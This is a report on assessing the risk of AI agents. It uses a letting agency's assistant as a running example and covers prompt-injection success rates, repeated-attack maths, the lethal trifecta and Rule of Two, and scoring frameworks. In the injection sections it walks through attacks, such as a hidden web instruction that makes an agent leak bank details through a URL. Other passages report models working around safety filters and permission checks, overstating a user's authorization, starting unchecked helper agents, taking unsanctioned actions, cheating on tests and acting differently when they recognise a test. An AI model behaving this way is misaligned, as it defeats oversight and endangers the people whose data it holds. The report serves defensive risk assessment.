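The case for classifying by use is that the harm depends on what people rely on the system for. The same model with the same tools can give a wrong answer about bin collection or about somebody's credit, and the error about credit can do more harm. Legislators can also list the uses that worry them without predicting the technology, which is why the AI Act can cover agents that didn't exist when it was drafted. And outsiders can check a use fairly easily, because it appears in the provider's own documents.

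Classifying an AI system by its use can miss risks that come from new tools. For example, a letting agency's assistant that used to draft text offline might be given access to email and the tenant database. A stranger's message could then make it send out tenants' bank details, but it would stay in the same class under the AI Act because its use has not changed.

A practical argument for classifying by ability is that the developer can test a model once, before release, without knowing who will use it or for what. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is a memo based on a meeting of experts that an Oxford University group organised. It notes that ability tests are relatively simple to run and avoid uncertain estimates of how likely and how severe a harm would be. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides another argument, because a list of the agents' permissions would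 have underestimated what they could do.

Ratings based only on ability can understate a system's risk. The OCC's simple program that can start transactions has almost none of the abilities that developers test for, so it would get the lowest rating, yet one badly written rule could send thousands of payments to the wrong accounts. Caputo and colleagues also point out that ability tests show only the minimum a model can do, and can miss risks when a model is much better at some tasks than others. They recommend that risk tiers also take account of who will use a system and the conditions in which it will run.

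Access is a useful basis for classifying risk because the operator controls it and can look it up. It also changes when somebody adds a tool, so a risk class based on access is the most likely to prompt a review at the right time. Liu and colleagues base much of their scheme on access. They score how many systems an agent can reach, whether it can only read or can also carry out transactions, and how data could leave, and they tell users to reassess whenever the tools change. They demonstrate the scheme on an illustrative example, which can't show whether agents with higher scores cause more harm.

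An access-based scheme would underestimate the risk of an offline program that ranks job applicants. The program reads CVs that staff give it and prints a list. It has no browser, email account or other outbound path, so it looks about as safe as the letting agency's first drafter. But if it consistently ranks women below equally qualified men, it could deny thousands of people a fair chance at a job, and the AI Act rightly classifies it as high-risk.

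Access seems the best of the three for deciding when to reclassify an agent, because an agent's tools can change every week while its stated use stays the same for years. But access shouldn't determine the class alone, because the intended use determines which laws apply and who could suffer from a mistake, and the model's ability affects how far the operator can trust the limits on its access. An organisation can also put a system in a stricter class than the law requires. If the letting agency's lawyer reports that the assistant isn't high-risk under the AI Act, the agency knows which legal duties it can skip, but it still has to find out how likely the assistant is to leak a tenant's bank details.

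## Estimating how likely the agent is to be hijacked or to err

The letting agency's assistant could leak a tenant's bank details in at least three ways. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to send the details. It could attach the wrong file to a reply by mistake. Or a member of staff could ask it for the details and sell them. The harm to the tenant may be the same in each case, but the likelihood of each depends on different factors, and researchers test for each differently.

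It isn't always obvious who counts as an outsider when anyone can write to the agent. One test is whose requests the operator wants the agent to act on. The agency wants its assistant to answer tenants, so a tenant who poses as a neighbour to get the neighbour's phone number is a user misusing the assistant. If the same tenant hides a command in a PDF that the assistant should only read, that is prompt injection.

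### How often planted instructions work

To measure prompt injection, testers plant instructions in a web page, file or email, give the agent an ordinary task that involves reading it, and check whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) define the attack success rate in *RATION* as the fraction of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. They separately record whether the agent finished the user's task, because it can do both in one run. For example, an agency's assistant could correctly answer a tenant's question about a deposit while sending the tenant's file to a stranger, and nobody at the agency would have an obvious reason to look.

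Developers publish results like these in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. VentureBeat compares two results from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model instead operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An operator whose agent clicks through websites would badly underestimate the risk by relying on the coding result, even though the model is the same.

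Later models have mostly done better. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5, attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and could change its approach after a failure. Both rates are higher than the 0% for Opus 4.6, which is older still. The test may have become harder, which is a good reason not to compare rates from different cards.

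In the same card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

Tests by people outside the model's developer can give much higher rates. Du and colleagues, who work at the AI search company Perplexity and two US universities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on DTap, a benchmark that covers 14 areas of work. An automated attacker writes the planted instructions instead of filling in a fixed template. The attacks succeeded in 38.7% of runs, or 16.5% with the researchers' own defence. The defence blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, such as an email to somebody the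 user didn't name, and makes the agent reconsider when it is doing far more than it did in similar past tasks. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and the researchers stood to benefit from a benchmark on which their defence could show a large improvement. Even so, 38.7% is much higher than the figures for coding.

Older benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. AgentDojo, from 2024, was one of the first to test prompt injection against agents with realistic tools. Du and colleagues tested their defence on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks using the older GPT-4.1, partly because they needed a model that the attacks still fooled often enough to measure the defence's effect. The defence cut the attack success rate to 1.4% or less on all three. If a supplier in late 2026 quotes a low attack success rate on AgentDojo, the operator should ask for results from a newer test with an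 attacker that can adapt.

### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt has a probability p of working, the chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

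1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent resists 99% of attacks (p = 1%) and the attempts are independent, someone who sends it 100 hostile emails (n = 100) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 emails, the chance is over 99%.

The formula also shows how high the success rate could still be when every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 20. A tester who sees 200 failures can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1.5%, but can't show that it is zero. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit.

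Before using a published rate in the formula, an assessor has to know whether it applies to a single attempt or to a series of attempts. A figure like Fable 5's 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts, so that it already accounts for repetition. But if it is the share of single attempts that worked, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 56%, more than 100 times as high.

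Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate the risk from repeated attacks. For Opus 4.6, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts about 79% after eight attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist nearly everything. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts success in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts at each, but the attacker would succeed in only about 43%.

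That kind of variation makes the formula overestimate the risk, but it can underestimate the risk if an attacker learns from failures, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. Attackers can also copy each other. If a hundred letting agencies use the same assistant, a message that works on one will probably work on most of the others, so a single discovery could harm all their tenants in the same week. The formula is still useful for showing that repeated attempts increase the risk, but measured results for repeated attempts are better evidence where a developer publishes them.

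### Rules that don't need a rate

Two rules from 2025 avoid these difficulties because they depend only on what an agent can reach. One is Willison's lethal trifecta, which the inventory already covers. If the operator removes the private data, the untrusted content or the outbound path, the attacker loses that route. Willison criticized filters that catch 95% of attacks, calling that rate a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

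Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which the company proposed in October 2025, is broader. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check on them. Meta's list differs from the trifecta mainly because "change things" includes actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a record.

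The table applies both rules to some versions of the letting agency's assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta? | Breaks the Rule of Two? | Harm that could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read strangers' emails and the tenant database, and send email | Yes | Yes | Both rules catch the obvious one, a leak of tenants' details |
| Read strangers' emails and the tenant database, and change the repairs diary, with no outbound path | No | Yes | A stranger's email cancels everybody's boiler repairs |
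| Read public web pages and post on the agency's social media account, with no private data | No | No, if the agency doesn't count the account as sensitive | A planted instruction makes it advertise a flat that doesn't exist |
| Read rent records that only staff can edit, and email rent demands | No | No | It misreads a column and demands the wrong rent from 400 tenants |

Willison raised the problem with the social media example soon after Meta published its rule. He pointed out that untrusted input and the ability to change things can be harmful together even without private data. Both rules are also only about attackers, so they don't cover the rent demands, where the agent misreads a column without any attacker involved.

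The rules also depend on the operator labelling data sources correctly. Tenants typed the repair requests in the agency's database, so any request could contain an instruction, but the agency might still label the database as trusted. Meta's rule applies only within a single session, which creates a similar problem if the agent keeps notes between sessions. The agent could save a stranger's text on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and read the text back on Tuesday, when it has that access.

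Another criticism is that the rules are crude. They treat an agent that falls for 0.4% of attacks the same as one that falls for 40%, and many of the assistants people want have all three properties. But an operator can apply the rules in ten minutes, and they still apply when attackers get cleverer. It seems sensible to start from the rules and adjust the estimate using measurements. If an agent has all three properties, the assessor should assume that somebody will eventually hijack it. Anyone who wants a lower estimate should have to provide results from repeated attempts to hijack that model, in a similar setting, by an attacker that adapts.

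### Mistakes and unrequested actions

Researchers look for an agent's own errors either by giving it tasks designed to elicit harmful actions or by monitoring its ordinary work. The designed tasks reveal problems quickly, but they can't show how often those problems occur in normal use. Monitoring gives a better estimate of that frequency if it catches most errors.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the first method to older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers collected 328 cases in which agents had done something risky with simulated tools. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for more space and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. When asked whether a described action was risky, the models answered yes more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of the task,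 they identified the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When put in the same situation and left to act, they behaved completely safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

The researchers chose situations that had already gone wrong, so those last figures are not error rates for everyday work. Newer models may also do much better. The gap between the first test and the last is still useful, because it shows that an operator can't find out whether an agent will delete the wrong files by asking it whether deleting files is dangerous.

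Anthropic's September card reports results from monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off, also to finish the task. All of this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored.

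Even with a ceiling of one in 10,000 responses, the letting agency's assistant could produce about ten such workarounds a year if it gave 2,000 responses a week. The true number might be far lower, since an agent answering tenants encounters fewer permission checks than one that programs. It could also be higher, because Anthropic can count only the cases its monitoring caught.

Serious cases have also occurred, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026. *Updates on AISI's work*, the publications list of the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a report on a routine cybersecurity test in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). In September the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra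 took this kind of action in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In July it had reported that models cheated in every one of its tests of hacking ability.

Like the one at OpenAI, these incidents happened during work on hacking, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that answers emails. They do show that a more capable model isn't necessarily better behaved, so an operator who replaces a model shouldn't assume the new one will err no more often than the old one.

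Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which further complicates the estimate. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses how Anthropic looked for this awareness in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior. Until somebody measures that, an assessor can't tell whether error rates from such audits are too low or too high, though too low seems more likely.

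### Misuse by users

Testers measure misuse by giving a model requests it should refuse and counting how many it refuses. They also count how often it refuses legitimate requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. Improving one measure can worsen the other. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its programming agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless requests.

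The hardest of these tests use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's rules. In OpenAI's tests with hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a user can reword a request that fails, so the earlier point about repeated attempts also applies here.

Refusal rates are less useful for assessing the misuse an ordinary office should worry about. For example, a letting agency employee who wants an ex-partner's new address can ask the agency's AI assistant for a tenant's contact details, and the request looks just like a legitimate one. A model can't reliably refuse it without knowing why the person is asking. Anthropic's September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. For this kind of misuse, the assessor will learn more from how many people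 can use the agent, what their accounts let them see, and whether staff have misused the database before.

### Whether other barriers would stop the agent

A password or firewall may still stop an agent that makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions. How likely this is depends partly on how good the model is at hacking, and the best models improved very quickly at this during 2026.

In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every run they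 completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

The test favoured the models in several ways. The institute had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so a member of the public couldn't expect the same results. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login details. But the models had no internet access, and the institute regards the result as a minimum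 for what they can do.

The setup error makes the test less informative about an attacker on the internet, but arguably more relevant to someone running an agent. An agent on a company's network also starts inside it, and usually has a working login, which the models in the test did not. If the letting agency's assistant used a model of this class and could run programs on the office network, the agency shouldn't count on internal passwords to contain it. The model's safeguards would still help, since it might refuse to hack anything. If the assistant could only read and send email, it would have far fewer ways to use its hacking skill.

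### From test results to a yearly frequency

None of these rates shows how many times a year something will go wrong. For prompt injection, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts that reach the agent multiplied by the average chance that an attempt works. Laboratories measure only that chance, because every run in their tests contains an attack.

Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of hijacking the letting agency's assistant. If 20 such emails reach it a year, the agency should expect a successful attack about once in five years, but if 2,000 reach it, the agency should expect 20 a year. The agency can't learn from a system card which of these figures is closer to its own. Its email filter may record how many suspicious messages arrive, but only the ones it recognises, and most of those will be aimed at people. The number of hostile emails may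 also jump once criminals learn that a popular assistant is easy to fool. The estimate should therefore be a wide range, with a note of what would raise or lower it.

Mistakes are easier to estimate, because the agency knows how many emails its assistant handles and can run a trial. It could turn off the sending tool, have the assistant answer 300 old messages from tenants, and have somebody check each reply. If the checker found no serious errors, the agency could be fairly confident that the serious error rate was below 1%. But the assistant sends 1,000 emails a week, so a rate just under 1% would mean nearly ten serious errors a week. To be equally confident of no more than one a week, the agency would need about 3,000 replies without a serious error, and the test messages would have to resemble the ones tenants will send next year.

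## Rating the possible harm and assigning a class

The letting agency can now estimate how often its assistant might leak a file or misread a column, but it also needs to rate how bad each of these would be and combine the ratings into one risk class. The US government adopted a method for its own systems in 2004, and several organisations have since published schemes for AI agents. The schemes differ most in how much weight they give a single bad rating.

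### The US government's method

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, tells federal agencies how to rate the harm from a security failure. It separates three kinds of failure:

- A loss of confidentiality, when somebody sees information they aren't authorized to see.
- A loss of integrity, when somebody changes or destroys information without authorization.
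- A loss of availability, when people can't use a system or its information when they need to.

Each possible harm gets a rating of low, moderate or high. Low means limited harm, such as a minor financial loss. Moderate means serious harm, such as a significant financial loss or an injury that isn't life-threatening. High means severe or catastrophic harm, such as deaths or an organisation being unable to do one of its main jobs.

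The assessor rates each type of information in the system separately. For each of the three kinds of failure, the assessor gives the system the highest rating that any of its information received. A companion standard, FIPS 200, assigns the whole system the highest of those three ratings.

The letting agency might fill in the ratings like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
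|---|---|---|---|
| Property adverts | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Tenants' addresses and bank details | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Repair requests, including reports of gas leaks | Low | High | High |
| The whole assistant | Moderate | High | High |

A thief with a tenant's bank details could do serious damage but is unlikely to cause a death, whereas someone could die if the assistant loses a report of a gas leak. The assistant is therefore a high-impact system, even though it receives only a few such emails a year. If the agency had a phone line for gas leaks and could be sure that tenants used it, the remaining repair requests might rate moderate, and so would the assistant.

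FIPS 199 rates only the possible harm, so NIST tells agencies to combine the result with information about threats and weaknesses when they assess risk. FIPS 199 also assumes that the ratings of the information cover the worst case for the whole system, so the assessor doesn't have to rate the programs that use the information. This simplification causes problems when the system being rated is an agent.

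This method works for a filing system, but it would give the agency's offline drafter the same ratings as the assistant that can email strangers if staff pasted the same tenants' details and repair requests into the drafter. A new tool changes the result only if it brings in more sensitive information. The definitions also cover harm to the organisation and to individuals, with no obvious place for harm to another company, such as the harm OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

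### Twelve scores in the TrustX framework

The TrustX framework of July 2026 rates both what an agent can do and the data it holds. Liu and colleagues have the assessor score twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. The last column of the table gives their scores for a typical tool-using agent, which calls outside services while a person watches and can step in.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Example |
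|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person must be involved in every action | The agent acts and a person can step in | Nobody oversees it as it runs | 2 |
| Decision scope | The task in hand | One department or function | The whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chains of actions | Continuous loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or edits content | Carries out transactions | 2 |
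| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other companies' systems, or several domains | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user or a few | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or the effects spread | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Runs fleets of agents | 1 |
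| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the company's most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Builds up across sessions or by inference | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths | 3 |

The scores add up to 25, an average of 2.08. The framework then assigns one of three classes:

- High, if any dimension scores 3 or if the user can only watch the agent and switch it off.
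- Medium, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- Low, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The example is rated high because system reach and data egress both score 3. It would still be high if the other ten dimensions scored 1.

Under these rules, an agent's highest score determines its class, so an assessor doesn't need to calculate the average. Liu and colleagues write that the average helps to separate medium from low, but it never changes the result. An agent with any 3 is high, whatever its average. An agent with no 3 but at least one 2 is medium because of that 2. The remaining agents score 1 on everything, so their average is 1 and they are low.

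The low class is also very hard to reach. An agent that remembers anything during a session scores 2 for persistence, which makes it at least medium. Liu and colleagues score seven types of agent as illustrations, and four are high, three are medium and none is low. One of the medium types is a tool that suggests the next line of code to a programmer and can't change a file by itself.

Another of their examples shows how easily a score can go wrong. Their transaction agent makes purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. It should score 3 for carrying out transactions, which would put it in the high class. As published, it is rated medium, while a decision-support tool that only gives advice is rated high because it may use regulated data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the scale differently.

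### Stanford's levels and Singapore's list of risks

Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, the university's guide to its own AI systems, uses three risk levels and no scores. Systems that only search or summarise, such as a research chatbot, are typically low risk. Moderate-risk systems might analyse internal business data or call tools within a set workflow. High-risk systems might change sensitive records, work across the university's main databases without human oversight, or take actions that are hard to undo. Stanford's high-risk examples include admissions screening and medical diagnosis aids.

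The guide is short enough for people to use, but its levels overlap. Each level covers systems with "any of the following" features, so one agent can belong to several. For example, an agent that can read confidential budgets but not change them has a feature of the low level (read-only actions) and one of the moderate level (access to internal business data). The sensible reading is that the highest matching level applies, though the guide doesn't state this.

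Stanford also labels each agent by where it works and whom it affects. An individual agent helps one person, an internal workflow agent does departmental work, and an external-facing agent deals with outsiders. The letting agency's assistant would be external-facing, so a reviewer would know that the people most likely to suffer from its mistakes aren't the ones who chose to use it.

The Singapore framework, by Khoo and colleagues, rates individual risks and doesn't give the agent an overall class. (It shares the abbreviation ARC with TrustX.) An organisation keeps a register of what can go wrong with each capability. For each agent, it rates every applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then must deal with the risks that reach thresholds it has set.

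The first worked example is an imaginary research agent that searches the web and writes reports. The draft register has 38 risks that apply to it. One is that a malicious website hijacks the agent, which is rated 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood because attackers need no access to the system and have done it before. The company's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so this risk counts, but only ten of the 38 do. A second imaginary agent, which builds and tests web apps, has 48 applicable risks, and 25 of them count, partly because its company set a lower threshold for likelihood.

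A list like this is more useful to the people fixing the problems than a single word such as "high". But the thresholds can exclude severe risks. A risk apparently has to meet both the impact and likelihood thresholds, so under the first company's settings, a catastrophic failure rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would be left off the list. Khoo and colleagues also say that harm from interactions between capabilities is a common risk that remains after an organisation applies its controls.

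### Levels of autonomy

Several schemes borrow a scale of autonomy levels from an essay by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The scale has five levels, each named after the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
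3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes another scale with a "consultant" level, but in that one the AI system advises the person. An organisation that writes "consultant" on a form should add who advises whom.

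An agent's autonomy level isn't enough to assign it a risk class, because the harm it can do also depends on its tools. Feng and his colleagues call this second factor "agency" and separate it from autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator can do very little, even though it may run all day without supervision. Another agent may have dozens of tools but low autonomy, because it asks before using any of them.

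They also warn that levels 4 and 5 can differ less than they seem to. If an agent needs only a quick click from its user to go ahead, its risks are similar to those of an agent that doesn't ask. The letting agency could truthfully put its assistant at level 4 while a member of staff approves 200 emails a day without reading them.

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) published in November 2025, combines autonomy and agency in four "scopes". AWS illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 the agent finds a free time and the user books it. In Scope 2 the agent asks permission to send the invitation, and in Scope 3 it sends it without asking. In Scope 4 it reads the summary of an earlier meeting, notices that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a time although nobody told it to.

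AWS defines agency and autonomy separately and notes that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. But in its table of scopes the two rise together, from none to limited, high and full. An agent that searches company records all night without being asked but can't change them has no obvious place in the table.

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance industry group, Huang (2025) argues that AWS confuses whether an agent can read or write with how independently it works. He also objects to the name "No Agency" for Scope 1, since even a read-only agent decides what to look up and can reveal confidential information. Both criticisms seem right.

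Huang's replacement is a grid. Read-only agents score 1, write-only agents score 2, and agents that can both read and write score 3. The assessor multiplies this score by 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high autonomy. The highest possible score is 9, but a read-only agent can score at most 3.

The grid gives odd results even for Huang's own example, an agent that looks for fraud in millions of transactions a day but can't block any of them. This agent scores 3 (1 × 3) and a write-only agent that needs approval for each action scores 2 (2 × 1), although Huang calls the fraud agent "inherently lower risk" than the write-only one. He also lists mass data theft among the fraud agent's main risks, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum score of 3 out of 9.

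### A read-only agent that leaks

Suppose the letting agency builds a second agent that helps staff answer questions. It can read tenants' files and open web pages. It has no email account and can't change records, so everybody calls it read-only.

A member of staff asks the agent to check an applicant's employer. The employer's website contains a hidden instruction to look up a tenant's bank details and then open a certain web address with the account number added to the end. If the agent follows the instruction, the account number goes to whoever runs the site at that address, just as it could through a link preview. The agent would then have leaked the bank details by reading two web pages and a file, without changing anything at the agency.

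The schemes rate this agent very differently:

| Scheme | How it would rate this agent |
|---|---|
| FIPS 199 | Moderate for confidentiality, with or without the browser |
| TrustX | High, because data can leave by an external path |
| Stanford | Has features of at least the low and moderate levels |
| Singapore | No overall class, but hijacking by a website is likely to count as a risk |
| AWS | Scope 1 if the agent follows fixed steps, otherwise unclear |
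| Huang's grid | Between 1 and 3 out of 9 |

TrustX handles this case correctly because it covers outbound paths separately from what the agent may change. The Singapore framework also handles it well, since its hypothetical research agent scores 4 and 5 for hijacking even though it only reads the web.

Without the browser or any other outbound path, the agency's second agent would be much safer, though it could still give staff wrong answers and a dishonest employee could still misuse it. "Read-only means low risk" is a reasonable rule only for an agent that has no outbound path and whose answers aren't used to decide anything important, such as who gets a home.

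### Averages, maximums and combinations

A scheme with several ratings needs a rule for combining them into one class. The simplest rule is to take the average, but many low ratings can then hide a severe risk. Suppose an agent scores 3 for reversibility, because it can permanently delete files, and 1 on the other eleven TrustX dimensions. Its total is 14 and its average is 1.17. The tool that suggests code to programmers scores 2 on two dimensions and 1 on the rest, so it has the same total and average.

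Liu and colleagues take the maximum for this reason, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. But this puts most useful agents in the top class. Any agent that works with another company's system scores 3 for system reach, even if it only looks up train times. Adding dimensions pushes more agents into the top class. If each agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the scores were independent, 72% of agents would be in that class. Real scores tend to rise together, which lowers that figure, but a company with 40 agents could easily find 30 of them in the top class, leaving reviewers with very little guidance on where to start.

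Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too strict, and mention speech technology in Britain's National Health Service as a useful product with high-risk features. They reply that developers who learn of such a feature early can build in protection. This is a fair reason to flag the feature, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose between 30 agents with the same flag.

Both rules treat each rating separately, so they miss harm that comes only from a combination. For example, two agents that can read confidential files and send messages through several controlled outputs each score 2 for data sensitivity and 2 for data egress. One reads only documents that staff wrote, while the other also reads emails from strangers, so it has the lethal trifecta and a stranger could direct it to send the files out. TrustX could give both agents identical scores, because none of its twelve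 dimensions covers who can write the material an agent reads.

An assessor can check directly for dangerous combinations, but only those on a list. Twelve dimensions make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and nobody will check them all for every agent. A list of combinations also misses harm caused by a single fault, such as sending the wrong rent demand to 400 tenants.

Rating complete scenarios seems better than rating separate features. For each harm, the assessor writes down what starts it, what the agent then reads or does, and who gets hurt. The assessor then rates the resulting harm using the three FIPS 199 levels. For example, if a stranger's email makes the assistant send out the tenant database, the leak gets one rating, and the assessor doesn't need to combine separate scores for reading and sending. The agent's class is the highest rating among the scenarios that its access makes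 possible.

Likelihood comes in when the assessor decides which stories to leave out. A story should stay in unless there is good evidence that it is very unlikely. (Whether a control, such as approval by a person, should count as a reason to lower the class is a separate question.)

For the letting agency, the stories might be:

| What happens | Rating |
|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send out tenants' bank details | Moderate |
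| The assistant misreads a column and demands the wrong rent from 400 tenants | Moderate |
| The assistant files a report of a gas leak as a routine repair | High |
| The assistant gives the wrong day for bin collection | Low |

The assistant is in the high class because of the gas leak story, which involves no attacker. An assessor who considered only prompt injection would have put it in the moderate class. The method depends on somebody thinking of the gas leak, so people who know the work, such as the staff who answer the phones, should help write the stories.

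### Known faults of risk matrices

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination of the two a rating such as low, medium or high. The Singapore framework's two five-point scales could easily form such a matrix.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that these grids can mislead. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also put very different risks in the same box or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

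Suppose the letting agency's matrix counts a harm as frequent if it happens at least 50 times a year and as severe if it costs at least £500. Wrongly waived late fees happen 40 times a year and cost £400 each, so they are neither frequent nor severe, and the matrix rates them low. Refunds to the wrong account happen five times a year and cost £700 each, so they are severe but not frequent, and the matrix rates them medium. The matrix therefore rates the refunds higher, even though they cost £3,500 a year in total and the waived fees cost £16,000.

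This kind of error is most likely when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than random guessing. Agents probably fit this pattern, since their emails often contain small mistakes but rarely disastrous ones.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, the condition his argument depends on, but the matrix still ranked the real infections in a sensible order. To reproduce Cox's error, the researchers had to add invented infections that followed the same general pattern. They also confirmed that one box can hold very different risks, because the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. They recommend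 keeping matrices as one input to decisions, not as the main basis for them.

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management for practitioners, replies to Cox that other risk tools have the same limits and that a matrix can get a workshop to a result quickly. Both points are true. If five people at the letting agency argue about which box a gas leak belongs in, they will probably learn something whichever box they choose. But their choice can mislead someone who wasn't in the room and treats the box as a measurement.

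The design of the grid also affects how well people understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports online experiments with 2,699 people. A matrix wasn't always clearer than plain text, but people understood it better if the labels showed how steeply the scale rose. An axis marked "once a year, 10 times, 100 times" is therefore likely to work better than one marked 1, 2, 3. Such labels also make it harder to multiply two of them together, as Huang's grid does, and treat the result as an amount of risk.

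### Whether assessors agree

None of the schemes for agents described here comes with published evidence that independent assessors reach the same class, so an agent's class may depend on who assesses it. If the letting agency used TrustX, one assessor might score tenants' bank details as confidential (2) and another as regulated (3), and that difference alone can move an agent from medium to high.

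Related work has done little to measure how reliable such ratings are. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel of staff scored agent products from 1 to 10, but nobody kept the individual scores, so the researchers couldn't calculate how far the panel agreed. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme in which language models assign the ratings, includes a plan to compare repeated runs and different models. That would show whether the models are consistent, but several models can agree on a wrong rating.

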